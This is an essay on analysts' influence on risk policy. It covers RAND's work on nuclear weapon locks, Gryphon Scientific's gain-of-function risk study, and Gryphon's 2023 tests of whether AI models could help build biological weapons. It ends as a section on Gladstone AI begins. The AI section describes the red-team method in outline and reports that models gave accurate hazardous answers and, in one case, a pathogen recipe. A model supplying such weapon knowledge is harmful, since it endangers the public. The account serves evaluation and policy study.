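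In a 1957 study, Sandia's analysts proposed an acceptable level of risk, at which accidental detonations would kill about as many Americans in an average year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. Martin Hellman declines to endorse that standard in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. An average can also mislead. A detonation that killed 100,000 people once in a thousand years would average 100 deaths a year, but nobody could have told from a few years of experience whether the true rate was once in a thousand years or once in fifty.

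### What a clean record can show

No American nuclear weapon had detonated by accident by 1958. Iklé and his colleagues argued that this gave little assurance about the future, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the chance of an accidental detonation is the same, *p*, in every year, and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* years without a detonation is then:

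*chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ*

The table applies this formula to the 13 years from 1945 to 1958, and to the 81 years from 1945 to 2026.

| True risk per year | Chance of 13 clean years | Chance of 81 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% | Almost zero |
| 5% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 88% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% |

A 5% annual risk of an accidental nuclear detonation would be intolerable, but even at that risk there was about an even chance of having none in 13 years, which was the record officials could point to in 1958. At the usual 95% standard of confidence, 13 years without one rule out only risks above about 21% a year. After 81 such years the limit falls to about 3.6%, still far above anything a government would knowingly accept.

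Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability using new evidence, gives a similar answer. If an analyst in 1958 had initially thought annual risks of 5% and 0.1% were equally likely, 13 years without an accidental detonation should have lowered the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 34%. The result depends on the starting guess, which cannot be derived from the record. *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, still favors Bayesian methods for estimating the risk of nuclear war, because classical statistics works poorly with so little data.

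The calculation also makes the record look more reassuring than it was, because it assumes that conditions stay the same. Suppose the true risk of a detonation was 3 in 100,000 each time crews moved or handled a weapon. They would have had a 74% chance of doing so 10,000 times without a detonation. If they then handled weapons another 30,000 times at the same risk, the chance of at least one detonation would be 59%. These numbers are invented, but the armed forces were acquiring more weapons and spreading them more widely. Most of their experience was also with the older bombs, whose capsules were kept separately.

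Close calls can be more informative than a count of detonations. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither produced a nuclear explosion, so the count of accidental detonations stayed at zero. But Sandia's designers had disagreed in 1955 over whether bombs needed both a low-voltage and a high-voltage arming switch, and the engineer in charge of this type had chosen only the low-voltage one. Stevens writes that the difference later proved important, and refers to Goldsboro. In the Sandia paper *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Jason Weaver likewise notes "numerous accidents" and close calls alongside the absence of any accidental or unauthorised detonation.

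### People as a source of failure

Engineers can estimate how often a switch fails. If two switches each fail once in a thousand times, independently of each other, both will fail together once in a million. But a technician who understands the circuit can close both on purpose, and the one-in-a-million figure does not measure that risk. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan 2015) treats the human factor as central to assessing nuclear risk for the same period of clean results.

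Iklé later recalled that a single airman might have had access to a weapon and could have caused an unauthorised detonation alone. Many thousands of people handled weapons, and the armed forces could not assume that all of them would remain sane, sober and loyal. Aronson's psychiatric training was relevant because screening might identify some dangerous people but would miss others.

Iklé's proposed safeguards dealt with different failures. Requiring two people to be in charge of critical controls at all times would prevent a careless or deranged man from acting alone. Sensors could keep a weapon's circuits open until it had gone through an event such as a missile launch, which would protect it from mishaps in storage and transport. But two people might conspire, and a sensor could not distinguish an authorised launch from an unauthorised one. Iklé therefore also recommended a coded lock,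 which Stevens describes as sealed inside the warhead.

### The Air Force's response

RAND sent Iklé to brief the Pentagon. Decades later, in *Fred Ikle: We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, he recalled that General Curtis LeMay heard about the study and ordered "a blizzard of actions" to implement every recommendation. LeMay was then the Air Force's second most senior officer and could change its procedures quickly.

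He could not have installed the locks, however, because nobody had built them yet and the AEC's laboratories were responsible for the insides of warheads. The armed services, including the Air Force, still opposed locks in the early 1960s. Iklé's account is more believable for the rules about people, which an Air Force general could impose on his own.

Stevens writes that Iklé's work at RAND contributed to the Human Reliability Program, which screens people in sensitive nuclear jobs. He also credits Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, a member of the Air Force safety group. A colleague recalled that Rawlings had realised hardware could not make weapons safe enough unless the people around them behaved with discipline. Stevens calls that insight crucial to both the screening program and the two-man rule.

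In June 1960 a Defense Department directive extended the Air Force group's methods to all the services. It required "positive measures" to prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching, firing or releasing a weapon without proper orders. Stevens connects this requirement to Iklé's main concern, though he does not show that the directive's drafters took it from the RAND memorandum.

### How Sandia's switch reached Congress

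Iklé visited Sandia while working on his study and looked at the safety devices its engineers were developing. He was also in contact with Carl Carlson, who was preparing Sandia's own report on how to make future weapons safer. Carlson suggested a locked cap over the connector that carried electrical signals into a warhead, and the Army later used the idea on some missiles. Carlson's report took about a year to get through coordination and came out in February 1959, four months after Iklé's.

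The coded switch inside the weapon came from a more specific engineering problem. Sandia was adding sensors that detected a missile's flight, but these would not work on an atomic demolition munition, which soldiers would place by hand. Sandia engineer Don Wilkes invented an electromechanical switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In 1960 two of his colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described it at a routine briefing for Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, which had designed the first atomic bombs.

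In December 1960 Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses of Congress. The committee wanted to know whether American troops really controlled the nuclear weapons that the United States had assigned to allied forces. It had an unusual right to find out, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Defense Department to keep it "fully and currently informed" about the department's nuclear activities. According to James Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, this requirement included matters the department had not yet decided.

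The findings alarmed committee members. At a closed session in February 1961, Representative Chet Holifield discussed the Jupiter missiles in Italy, which could be launched only with a key held by an American officer. He said the Italians only had to hit the officer with a blackjack "and they have got his key". The remark appears in *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013), from the National Security Archive, a nonprofit that obtains and publishes declassified documents. Committee members also asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, an archive briefing that OpEdNews reposted.

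Agnew saw that Wilkes's switch could address this problem, because an ally who seized a locked weapon would still need the code. In an early version, two people attached a decoder by cable and entered a four-digit code, of which each knew only two digits. The switch then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock.

### Kennedy's order

Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. Three committees under Defense Department officials or senior officers studied the idea in 1961 and early 1962. Some recommended no new hardware because their members thought guards and procedures were enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.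 The armed services insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link" (PAL), which emphasised that it would let them fire.

Meanwhile, Cotter and Smith took prototypes on commercial flights from Albuquerque to Washington and demonstrated them to civilian and military officials. On 29 May 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him a memorandum listing several options with their completion dates and costs, according to *The President and the Bomb*. Kennedy chose the fifth option on 6 June. His order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buy devices for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. Congress gave the AEC an extra $23 million.

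According to the documents, the White House made the decision, and much of the pressure for it came from the Joint Committee. It is hard to see why a new administration would have overruled the Joint Chiefs so soon without the committee's findings. Agnew connected the political problem with the technical solution, and Sandia had a working switch to offer. Stevens is the main source for the laboratories' part. His account should be read with some caution because he was a Sandia veteran and had no personal role in the lock program. He relied on documents and conversations with people who had worked on it.

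RAND's influence was less direct. Stevens credits Iklé's memorandum with drawing national attention to the risk and supporting further research on hardware. He also thinks it may contain the first description of what became the permissive action link. American officials wanted the locks partly to stop "a psychotic attempt to fire one" of the weapons, a phrase quoted by the National Security Archive. Iklé had studied that kind of danger, but officials could have had the same concern without reading him. If he had never written the memorandum, Sandia would probably still have had a switch to show Agnew, though perhaps with less support for developing it.

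### How far the locks spread

Carrying out the order took years. Air Force units with custody of missiles received conversion kits about seven months after the AEC released the money, but the locks' batteries and chargers were unreliable. Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to help fix them, and Stevens recalls "extreme resentment" among the military. In March 1963 the White House gave the program the highest national priority in *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*. More than a year later, the deputy defense secretary was still writing to Bundy about a "modified installation" of the devices on various weapons, according to the *Document Library* of The President and the Bomb.

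Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles based in the United States. *Permissive Link for Minuteman* records that in August 1963 the Defense Department put off a decision on them until it had a feasibility study. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later said that he had personally made sure the missiles received locks. Decades afterwards, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told him that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to all zeros, so that every crew knew them. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes McNamara's reply that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". The Air Force has denied ever using such a code.

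If Blair was right, the military installed the equipment but removed most of the control it was supposed to provide. Stevens describes a less disputed example from a later bomb, the B61-5. The bomb had a safety device operated by a signal that the older F-4 aircraft could not send in flight. Stevens argued that ground crews should send the signal as late as possible, but the Air Force bypassed the device when crews loaded the bomb. Aircraft then stood on alert with one of their bombs' two main protections against accidental detonation already bypassed.

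A permissive action link would not have solved that problem, because it controls who can use a weapon. Other devices prevent an accidental explosion in a crash or fire. Sandia deliberately kept the two separate, since commanders want a use-control lock to open as soon as an authorised order arrives, but safety engineers want the circuits to stay disconnected until the weapon is irrevocably on its way. Kennedy's locks therefore dealt mainly with unauthorised detonation, one of the two risks named in the title of Iklé's memorandum.

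### Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases

An earlier RAND study was more directly tied to a decision. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to choose overseas bases for its bombers. The choice seemed to be mainly a question of cost, and bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, and his colleagues instead studied how many bombers would survive a surprise attack and still reach their targets. By that measure the nearest bases could be the worst, because Soviet aircraft could destroy the bombers on the ground.

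The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling. It gave 92 briefings by the usual count, many of them to officers who could find faults in the analysis or block its recommendations, and finished the full report in 1954. Wohlstetter then took the broader argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), warning that the ability to strike back after a Soviet attack was far from guaranteed.

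Historians disagree about how much the study changed. *The indelicate balance of nuclear modernization* (2016), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reposted by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, calls RAND's warnings about vulnerable bombers "instrumental" in shaping American strategy and forces throughout the Cold War. Sceptics point out that Strategic Air Command was already buying tankers and longer-range bombers, which made it less dependent on foreign bases. LeMay, who commanded it at the time, also had little intention of waiting for a Soviet attack. The Air Force moved in the direction RAND recommended, but it may have begun doing so before the study.

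Wohlstetter had one clear advantage over Iklé. The Air Force paid for his study and could decide on its own where to put its bombers, but it could not install locks in warheads without the AEC or impose them on the Army and Navy.

### What the standing contract made possible

A firm hired only to find the cheapest bomber bases would have had good reason to answer that question, deliver its report and leave. Changing the question might have required a new contract, and nobody would have paid for dozens of extra briefings. RAND could change the question and give the briefings because the Air Force funded it as a research organisation over many years. Its analysts also had the security clearances and contacts to visit places such as Sandia, which an outsider on a short contract would have struggled to arrange.

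RAND could also do follow-up studies. *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* examined the political and military consequences if a weapon did go off, and the possibility that an enemy might stage an explosion to look like an American accident.

Sandia's contract with the AEC gave its engineers similar security, and also workshops. Stevens thought the laboratory's advantage was that it could demonstrate a device long before any customer asked for one. He wrote that the country had plenty of think tanks with concepts and manufacturers who could build to a contract, but few organisations that connected the two. Wilkes's switch was ready when Agnew needed it because Sandia had started work before Congress began to worry about allied bases.

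The arrangement also had drawbacks. Much of RAND's work was secret, so its sponsor had a large say in who could read or question it, and even the version of Iklé's memorandum now available has passages removed. RAND relied on one service for most of its income, so it had to consider how far it could annoy that service. The Joint Committee did not have this constraint and could press for the locks while every branch of the armed forces opposed them.

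## Gryphon Scientific's risk assessments of pathogen research and of AI in biology

In 2015 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, hired Gryphon Scientific, a small consultancy in Takoma Park, Maryland, for a single study of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. An advisory board drew up the questions, and Gryphon's task was narrower than that of RAND, whose long relationship with the Air Force let its analysts replace a question about the cost of bomber bases with one about surprise attack. In 2023 Gryphon's head, Rocco Casagrande, briefed White House officials on AI and biological weapons while the firm was also working for AI developers.

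### The pause and the commission

In 2012 two research groups reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal to people, so that it spread through the air between mammals. Supporters thought the work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains and develop vaccines. Opponents feared the altered virus would escape or that somebody would copy it. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research, a broad term that also covers many harmless experiments.

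Accidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 revived the argument, although none involved these experiments. On 17 October the government stopped new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to advise on the design of a risk study and recommend how officials should judge future proposals.

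On 5 May 2015, the NSABB unanimously approved its instructions for Gryphon's study, published as the *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015). According to Michael Selgelid, an ethicist whom NIH had hired for a separate analysis, the instructions covered laboratory accidents, crime and terrorism, the spread of gain-of-function research to more laboratories, the misuse of published results and harm to farm animals (*Gain-of-Function Research*, 2016). The board dropped a few topics so that Gryphon could concentrate on the most likely problems in the time available.

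NIH's science policy office administered NSABB, supervised Gryphon and passed information between them, according to a working-group draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). NIH also funded the research under review, and board member Kenneth Berns acknowledged at a public meeting in January 2016 that the agency had a vested interest in continuing it (NSABB minutes, 2016). NIH therefore had a stake in the findings of the contractor it supervised, though the board's public meetings made it harder to hide any pressure on the firm.

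News reports at the time put the contract at about $1.1 million. Casagrande presented his plan on the day the board approved its instructions, and he gave a progress report in September. The firm delivered a draft of about a thousand pages in December 2015 and a final version in April 2016.

### How the analysts estimated risk

Gryphon's estimate of accident risk multiplied three quantities, as Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explained to the board:

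*risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak*

To estimate the chance of an infection, the analysts drew fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to work out which failures must occur together to cause an accident. For example, a spill might infect a worker only if protective equipment also failed, and the infection might reach the public only if the worker then went home without telling anybody. Where published data were missing, the analysts interviewed laboratory staff about how often they performed certain experiments and which precautions they took.

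Gryphon estimated the chance that an outbreak would escape control with a model in which each infected person passes the virus to a random number of others. Many outbreaks in this model die out by chance, and measures such as isolation stop more of them. To estimate the harm from a global outbreak, Gryphon used a standard model that divides a population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. It ran the calculations many times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, and reported how widely the results varied.

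Human error dominated the accident risk. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), the Gryphon scientists Ritterson and Casagrande estimated, for example, that a laboratory's exhaust fan was about thirty times less likely to fail than a worker was to respond wrongly to the alarm if it did. Yet they found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, a study of bites to veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took most of their other rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace.

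Security threats needed a different approach because nobody could estimate how often a thief or saboteur would strike. The analysts reviewed past incidents and laboratories' defences to decide which threats were plausible. They then assumed that an attacker had already infected one or ten people and calculated the consequences.

NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. Gryphon could give only relative risks, which compare an altered virus with a natural one. The comparison works without good accident data because the unknown rate cancels out. If accidents happen *a* times a year with either virus, *s* is the chance of escape and *h* is the harm, then:

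*relative risk = (a × s₁ × h₁) ÷ (a × s₂ × h₂) = (s₁ × h₁) ÷ (s₂ × h₂)*

An altered virus that is twice as likely to escape control and would kill three times as many people is six times as risky as the original, whether accidents happen every year or once in a thousand years. An official deciding whether to fund the experiment also needs to know the original virus's absolute risk, because a sixfold increase might be tolerable if that virus is expected to cause one death per century, but would not be if it is expected to cause ten thousand.

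### What they found

Casagrande gave the board these estimates of the probability that work with each natural virus would cause a laboratory infection. The bracketed ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulations.

| Virus | Laboratory safety level | Chance of infection relative to seasonal flu |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | 2 | 1 (by definition) |
| Avian influenza | 3 | 0.43 (0.21–0.90), mostly infections of birds |
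| Pandemic influenza | 3 | 0.10 (0.07–0.15) |
| SARS | 3 | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 (0.006–0.02) |

Precautions explain part of the difference, since level 3 laboratories have stricter containment and better protection against inhaling a virus. Gryphon concluded that moving work on altered seasonal flu to level 3 might offset the added danger. The narrow ranges do not justify high confidence, however, because they reflect the uncertainty that the analysts put into the model. They would not show whether an error rate borrowed from a nuclear plant was wrong for a virus laboratory.

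Only a small minority of accidents, even with the most contagious flu viruses, would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Most of the alterations that Gryphon examined added little to the risk. The firm worried most about a flu virus that was as contagious as a pandemic strain and also killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Such a virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain then known.

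Gryphon found that if a crime secretly infected one member of the public just once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents. This is because a laboratory monitors its own staff and can isolate them, but nobody would be monitoring the victim of such a crime. Gryphon recommended giving security as much consideration as safety. Its figure is only the frequency at which the two risks would be equal, and the board's working group pointed out that nobody could say how likely such a crime was.

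The working group called the study thorough and objective, and warned readers not to rely on small differences. It considered increases of five to ten times substantial, but thought a doubling was probably within the margin of error.

### Critics on both sides

Gryphon used the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, as its baseline for pandemic flu. The firm treated the virus as the worst known flu and also as an acceptable risk, because the government allowed research on it. Tom Inglesby, who ran a health security centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, objected that permission to study a virus did not make its danger a reasonable standard for new experiments.

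The choice of baseline strain had a large effect on the results. The analysts found that hardly any alteration made pandemic flu much riskier, but the working group attributed this to the baseline, because a virus as bad as the 1918 strain is hard to make worse. A milder baseline would have made the same experiments look more dangerous. Casagrande replied that readers of the full report could compare any strains they liked. They could, but few officials were likely to redo the comparison in a thousand-page report whose executive summary used the 1918 strain.

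Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in the Netherlands had done one of the bird flu experiments, thought the study exaggerated the danger. He pointed out that nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant viruses, and that Gryphon had ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his. The lack of recorded infections was weak evidence of safety, like the absence of accidental nuclear detonations by 1958, because only a few laboratories had done such work, and only for a few years.

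Steve Eubank, who modelled epidemics at Virginia Tech, warned that Gryphon's models might treat related failures as independent. For example, if a spill has a one in a hundred chance of happening, and an independent one in a hundred chance of going unreported, the chance of an unreported spill is one in ten thousand. But if exhausted workers are more likely both to spill something and to fail to report it, so that half of all spills go unreported, the chance is one in two hundred. Eubank thought such errors could push the estimates in either direction.

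The account of the benefits drew sharper criticism. Inglesby said it mainly reflected the views of scientists who favoured the research. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, asked whether Gryphon had interviewed researchers who avoided such experiments. Corey Meyer of Gryphon answered that everyone the firm interviewed used both risky and safer methods, and that few people who used only safer methods had responded to its requests. This was a serious gap, because those people would have known most about when the risky methods were unnecessary. Casagrande's team had at least contacted everyone who had published an argument for or against the research.

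Relman also objected that the accident estimates assumed American standards of containment, although scientists elsewhere could repeat a published experiment in a laboratory with weaker containment. The working group acknowledged that Gryphon had studied only the kinds of laboratory that the federal government traditionally funded. *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* later questioned when the United States should support such research in countries with weaker safeguards.

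Critics had less than a month to check the work between the draft's release and the board's deadline for comments. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, therefore limited *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (Klotz, 2015) to the chapter on accidents.

### Risks in numbers, benefits in words

Gryphon described the benefits without estimating their size or likelihood. For example, it concluded that some gain-of-function methods were essential for developing seasonal flu vaccines, but it did not estimate how many lives those methods would save. The board's working group thought a description without numbers might be the best anyone could do, though it made the benefits hard to weigh against the risks.

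*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar et al., 2017) proposed getting around the problem by adding the risk to the public to each project's price, since funders already compare projects whose benefits are uncertain. A laboratory might have to buy liability insurance, or a public body might estimate the expected damage and charge for it. Scientists would then judge whether the experiment was worth its full cost.

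Suppose a hypothetical project has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. Its annual price would be $10 million. If the true chance could be a hundred times higher or lower, the price could be anywhere from $100,000 to $1 billion. The proposal therefore needs an estimate of absolute risk. Gryphon included some rough absolute estimates, but Casagrande called them the weakest part of the study and unsuitable as a basis for policy. Farquhar and colleagues preferred an explicit but uncertain estimate to a hidden one, because people can at least debate an explicit one. An insurer would face the same shortage of accident data.

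Ritterson and Casagrande wanted to improve the data first, so they proposed a national database in which laboratories would report accidents and near misses without fear of punishment. They compared it with the system that American aviation set up after a 1974 crash near Washington. A few weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, but the warning had not spread through the industry. They estimated that $5 million a year for safety research and reporting, about a thousandth of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute, would make a large difference.

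### From the board's advice to the 2017 framework

The board's working group drafted its recommendations before the January 2016 meeting and changed them substantially afterwards. The January draft reserved extra review for experiments likely to produce a virus that was highly contagious, highly virulent and resistant to control measures. Relman argued for dropping the last condition, because a virus that spread easily enough would be dangerous anyway. By May the working group had removed resistance as a separate condition and added a finding that some experiments should not take place at all, another point Relman had pressed. The board met on 24 May to complete its recommendations.

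The White House science office issued guidance for funding agencies in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, adopted a review framework based on the guidance that December, and NIH lifted the funding pause. Under the framework, a group of federal officials reviewed proposals for risky experiments before the funding agency made its decision.

| Subject | Gryphon's part | The board's part | Officials' decision in 2017 |
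|---|---|---|---|
| Which experiments need extra review | Found that viruses both contagious and deadly posed the greatest risk | Defined the research of concern by those two traits | Adopted a very similar definition |
| When to fund them | Compared risks and described benefits | Proposed principles, such as using a safer method if one would work as well | Adopted similar principles, with the decision left to the funding agency |
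| Accident data | Pressed for a national database | Recommended that the government consider one | Left it out of the January guidance |

The first row shows Gryphon's influence most clearly. The pause had covered projects that made the three viruses either deadlier or more contagious, while the board's definition required a resulting pathogen that was both. Gryphon's results supported that narrower definition, but critics of the research had worried about the same combination since 2012. The health department had also already introduced case-by-case review for some bird flu experiments in 2013. Gryphon probably made it easier for the board to exempt most gain-of-function research and concentrate on a small part of it. It seems less likely that officials would have chosen a very different system without the study.

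The last row is better documented and less encouraging. Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that the board had recommended the database because they and others had urged it to. Officials then dropped the idea.

### The policy since 2017

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the 2017 guidance with older rules on research that others could misuse, in a new policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than fourteen months, during which the administration cut the White House's biodefence staff.

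The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for experiments with any of seven outcomes if they could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers any disease-causing agent, whereas the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposal falls under the rules. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

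If an experiment only might have one of these outcomes, a new independent review body must examine it and make a recommendation, normally within 90 days, but the funding agency still makes the decision. At the 2016 meeting, Relman complained that institutions that both fund and conduct such research have a conflict of interest. A single review body for the whole government partly addresses his complaint, although the funding agencies are responsible for setting it up.

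Scientists disagreed about the resulting policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thought it could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese magazine article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who had argued against a precautionary approach at the board's 2016 meeting, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

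The 2025 suspensions show what these critics feared. Agencies halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects were to stay suspended until agencies issued their own guidance, due by 17 November 2026, and the review body was in place.

The policy keeps little of Gryphon's detailed analysis. The firm had found that many alterations added no significant risk and that the worst danger came from particular combinations, but any one of the seven outcomes can now trigger a ban. Reviewers could restore some of Gryphon's distinctions, depending on how they interpret the condition about serious consequences. Gryphon used the 1918 virus as its benchmark for acceptable risk because the government permitted work on it, but federal money can no longer pay for anyone to recreate that virus.

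Gryphon's method has lasted better than its findings. Researchers whose proposals might be dangerous must still prepare a risk-benefit assessment, so they face the same shortage of accident data that Gryphon did. In August 2026, NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy that would require the institutions it funds to report every incident in level 3 and level 4 laboratories, including potential exposures, on a standard form. They already have to report many of these incidents, but a standard form would make the reports easier to compare. The draft would not create the national, no-fault database that Gryphon's scientists requested.

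### Testing AI models and briefing the White House

Gryphon began working with AI developers in February 2023, after Anthropic asked the firm to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, describes the work in general terms. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would need and asked the models each one at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

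The models' answers often contained mistakes or false information, but the models answered almost every question correctly at least once, and some important ones nearly always. Casagrande said he was surprised and dismayed by how much accurate information they could provide.

A model that is only occasionally right is much less useful to an attacker than a reliable one. If a plan has ten steps and a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole plan right only about 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. Casagrande thought the models' errors might still be too frequent to support a long scientific project, but he expected that to change soon. With the developers' help, his team had asked versions resembling older models more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times over, and these versions did significantly worse. He told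 the senators that a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that models available a year later might be able to help an attacker.

He also described an experiment that RAND ran with Gryphon's help. Teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. He reported that teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but not on the science. He called the result preliminary because few teams had taken part, and he conceded in his statement that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison to measure how much the models helped. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment of the same design, which found no statistically significant difference in the overall viability of the plans.

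Casagrande brought a black box slightly larger than a Rubik's Cube to his White House briefing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande was a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, so the officials had good reason to take him seriously. But the demonstration could not show that someone without his training would have recognised a correct recipe or been able to use it.

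The briefing's effect on policy is uncertain. President Biden's AI executive order of October 2023 included a plan to make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders, which would have addressed part of the danger that the test tubes illustrated. The order names neither Casagrande nor Gryphon. The briefing may have made officials more willing to act, but the government had already issued guidance on DNA screening in 2010, and many other biosecurity experts were asking for stronger rules.

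President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had introduced the screening requirement, in January 2025. He then renewed the requirement in his May order on biological research and included it in that year's AI Action Plan, as Hopkins explains in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. It became the national policy that took effect in November 2026. That June, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research, by contrast, does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. For AI in biology, it only sets up a group of officials to monitor the field.

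### The developers' access and the developers' interests

Casagrande was advising the government about products made by his firm's clients. He was in a similar position to a contractor who advises both a regulator and the companies applying to it for licences, but the federal conflict-of-interest rules for contractors would not have covered an informal briefing.

The conflict could have biased Casagrande in either direction. A consultant who wants to keep a developer's business has a reason to play down what its model can do. But alarming results also create demand for more testing, which Gryphon sold, and established developers may benefit from safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In his public statement, Casagrande praised the leading companies for their attention to the problem and warned that their next models could be much more dangerous, which gives some support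 to both suspicions.

Officials accepted the conflict of interest and in return heard from someone who had seen evidence they could not easily have got elsewhere. An outsider with an ordinary subscription could have put Gryphon's questions to a public chatbot, but could not have tested simulated versions of older models thousands of times. Those tests were the basis for Casagrande's most useful warning, about how quickly the models were improving. In early 2023 the government had no dedicated centre for testing AI models, so an expert who refused to work with developers would have known less.

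For that reason, the access was probably worth the conflict of interest in 2023, provided that officials knew who Gryphon's clients were. Casagrande named Anthropic in his statement to the Senate, but the public record does not show whether he did so at the White House.

Disclosing a conflict of interest protects officials less when nobody else can check the evidence. NIH also had an interest in the outcome of the pathogen study, but Gryphon published its method, and critics such as Inglesby and Relman could publicly challenge the baseline and the interviews before the board finished its advice. The AI tests were largely secret. Publishing the questions and answers might have helped an attacker, and Casagrande told the senators that his statement covered only what he could share publicly. A second team with security clearances, the same access to the models and no AI developers among its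 clients could have repeated the tests without publishing them.

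## Gladstone AI's report on catastrophic AI risk for the State Department

Gryphon's pathogen study addressed questions that an advisory board had approved, and its findings were used in a formal policy review. By contrast, the founders of Gladstone AI, a four-person company, first spent more than a year warning officials about advanced AI. A State Department bureau they had briefed then asked for a report on the subject, and they won the contract to write it.

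### Briefings before the tender

Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who ran an AI start-up. According to VentureBeat, the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 convinced them that models would keep improving as developers made them larger. They left their company and spent the next twelve months studying AI safety and briefing defence and security leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain. A year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they were running courses on language models for senior American officials.

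They founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. *Gladstone Ai Usa*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal contractors, dates the company to 7 October 2021 and its registration for federal contracts to eight days later. Gladstone was therefore registered a year before the State Department issued its tender.

TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reported that officials at many of the early briefings agreed the risks were serious but told the brothers that another office was responsible. In late 2021 the brothers found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and had a mandate covering new technologies. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed it. In October 2022 the bureau put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks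 it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract that November.

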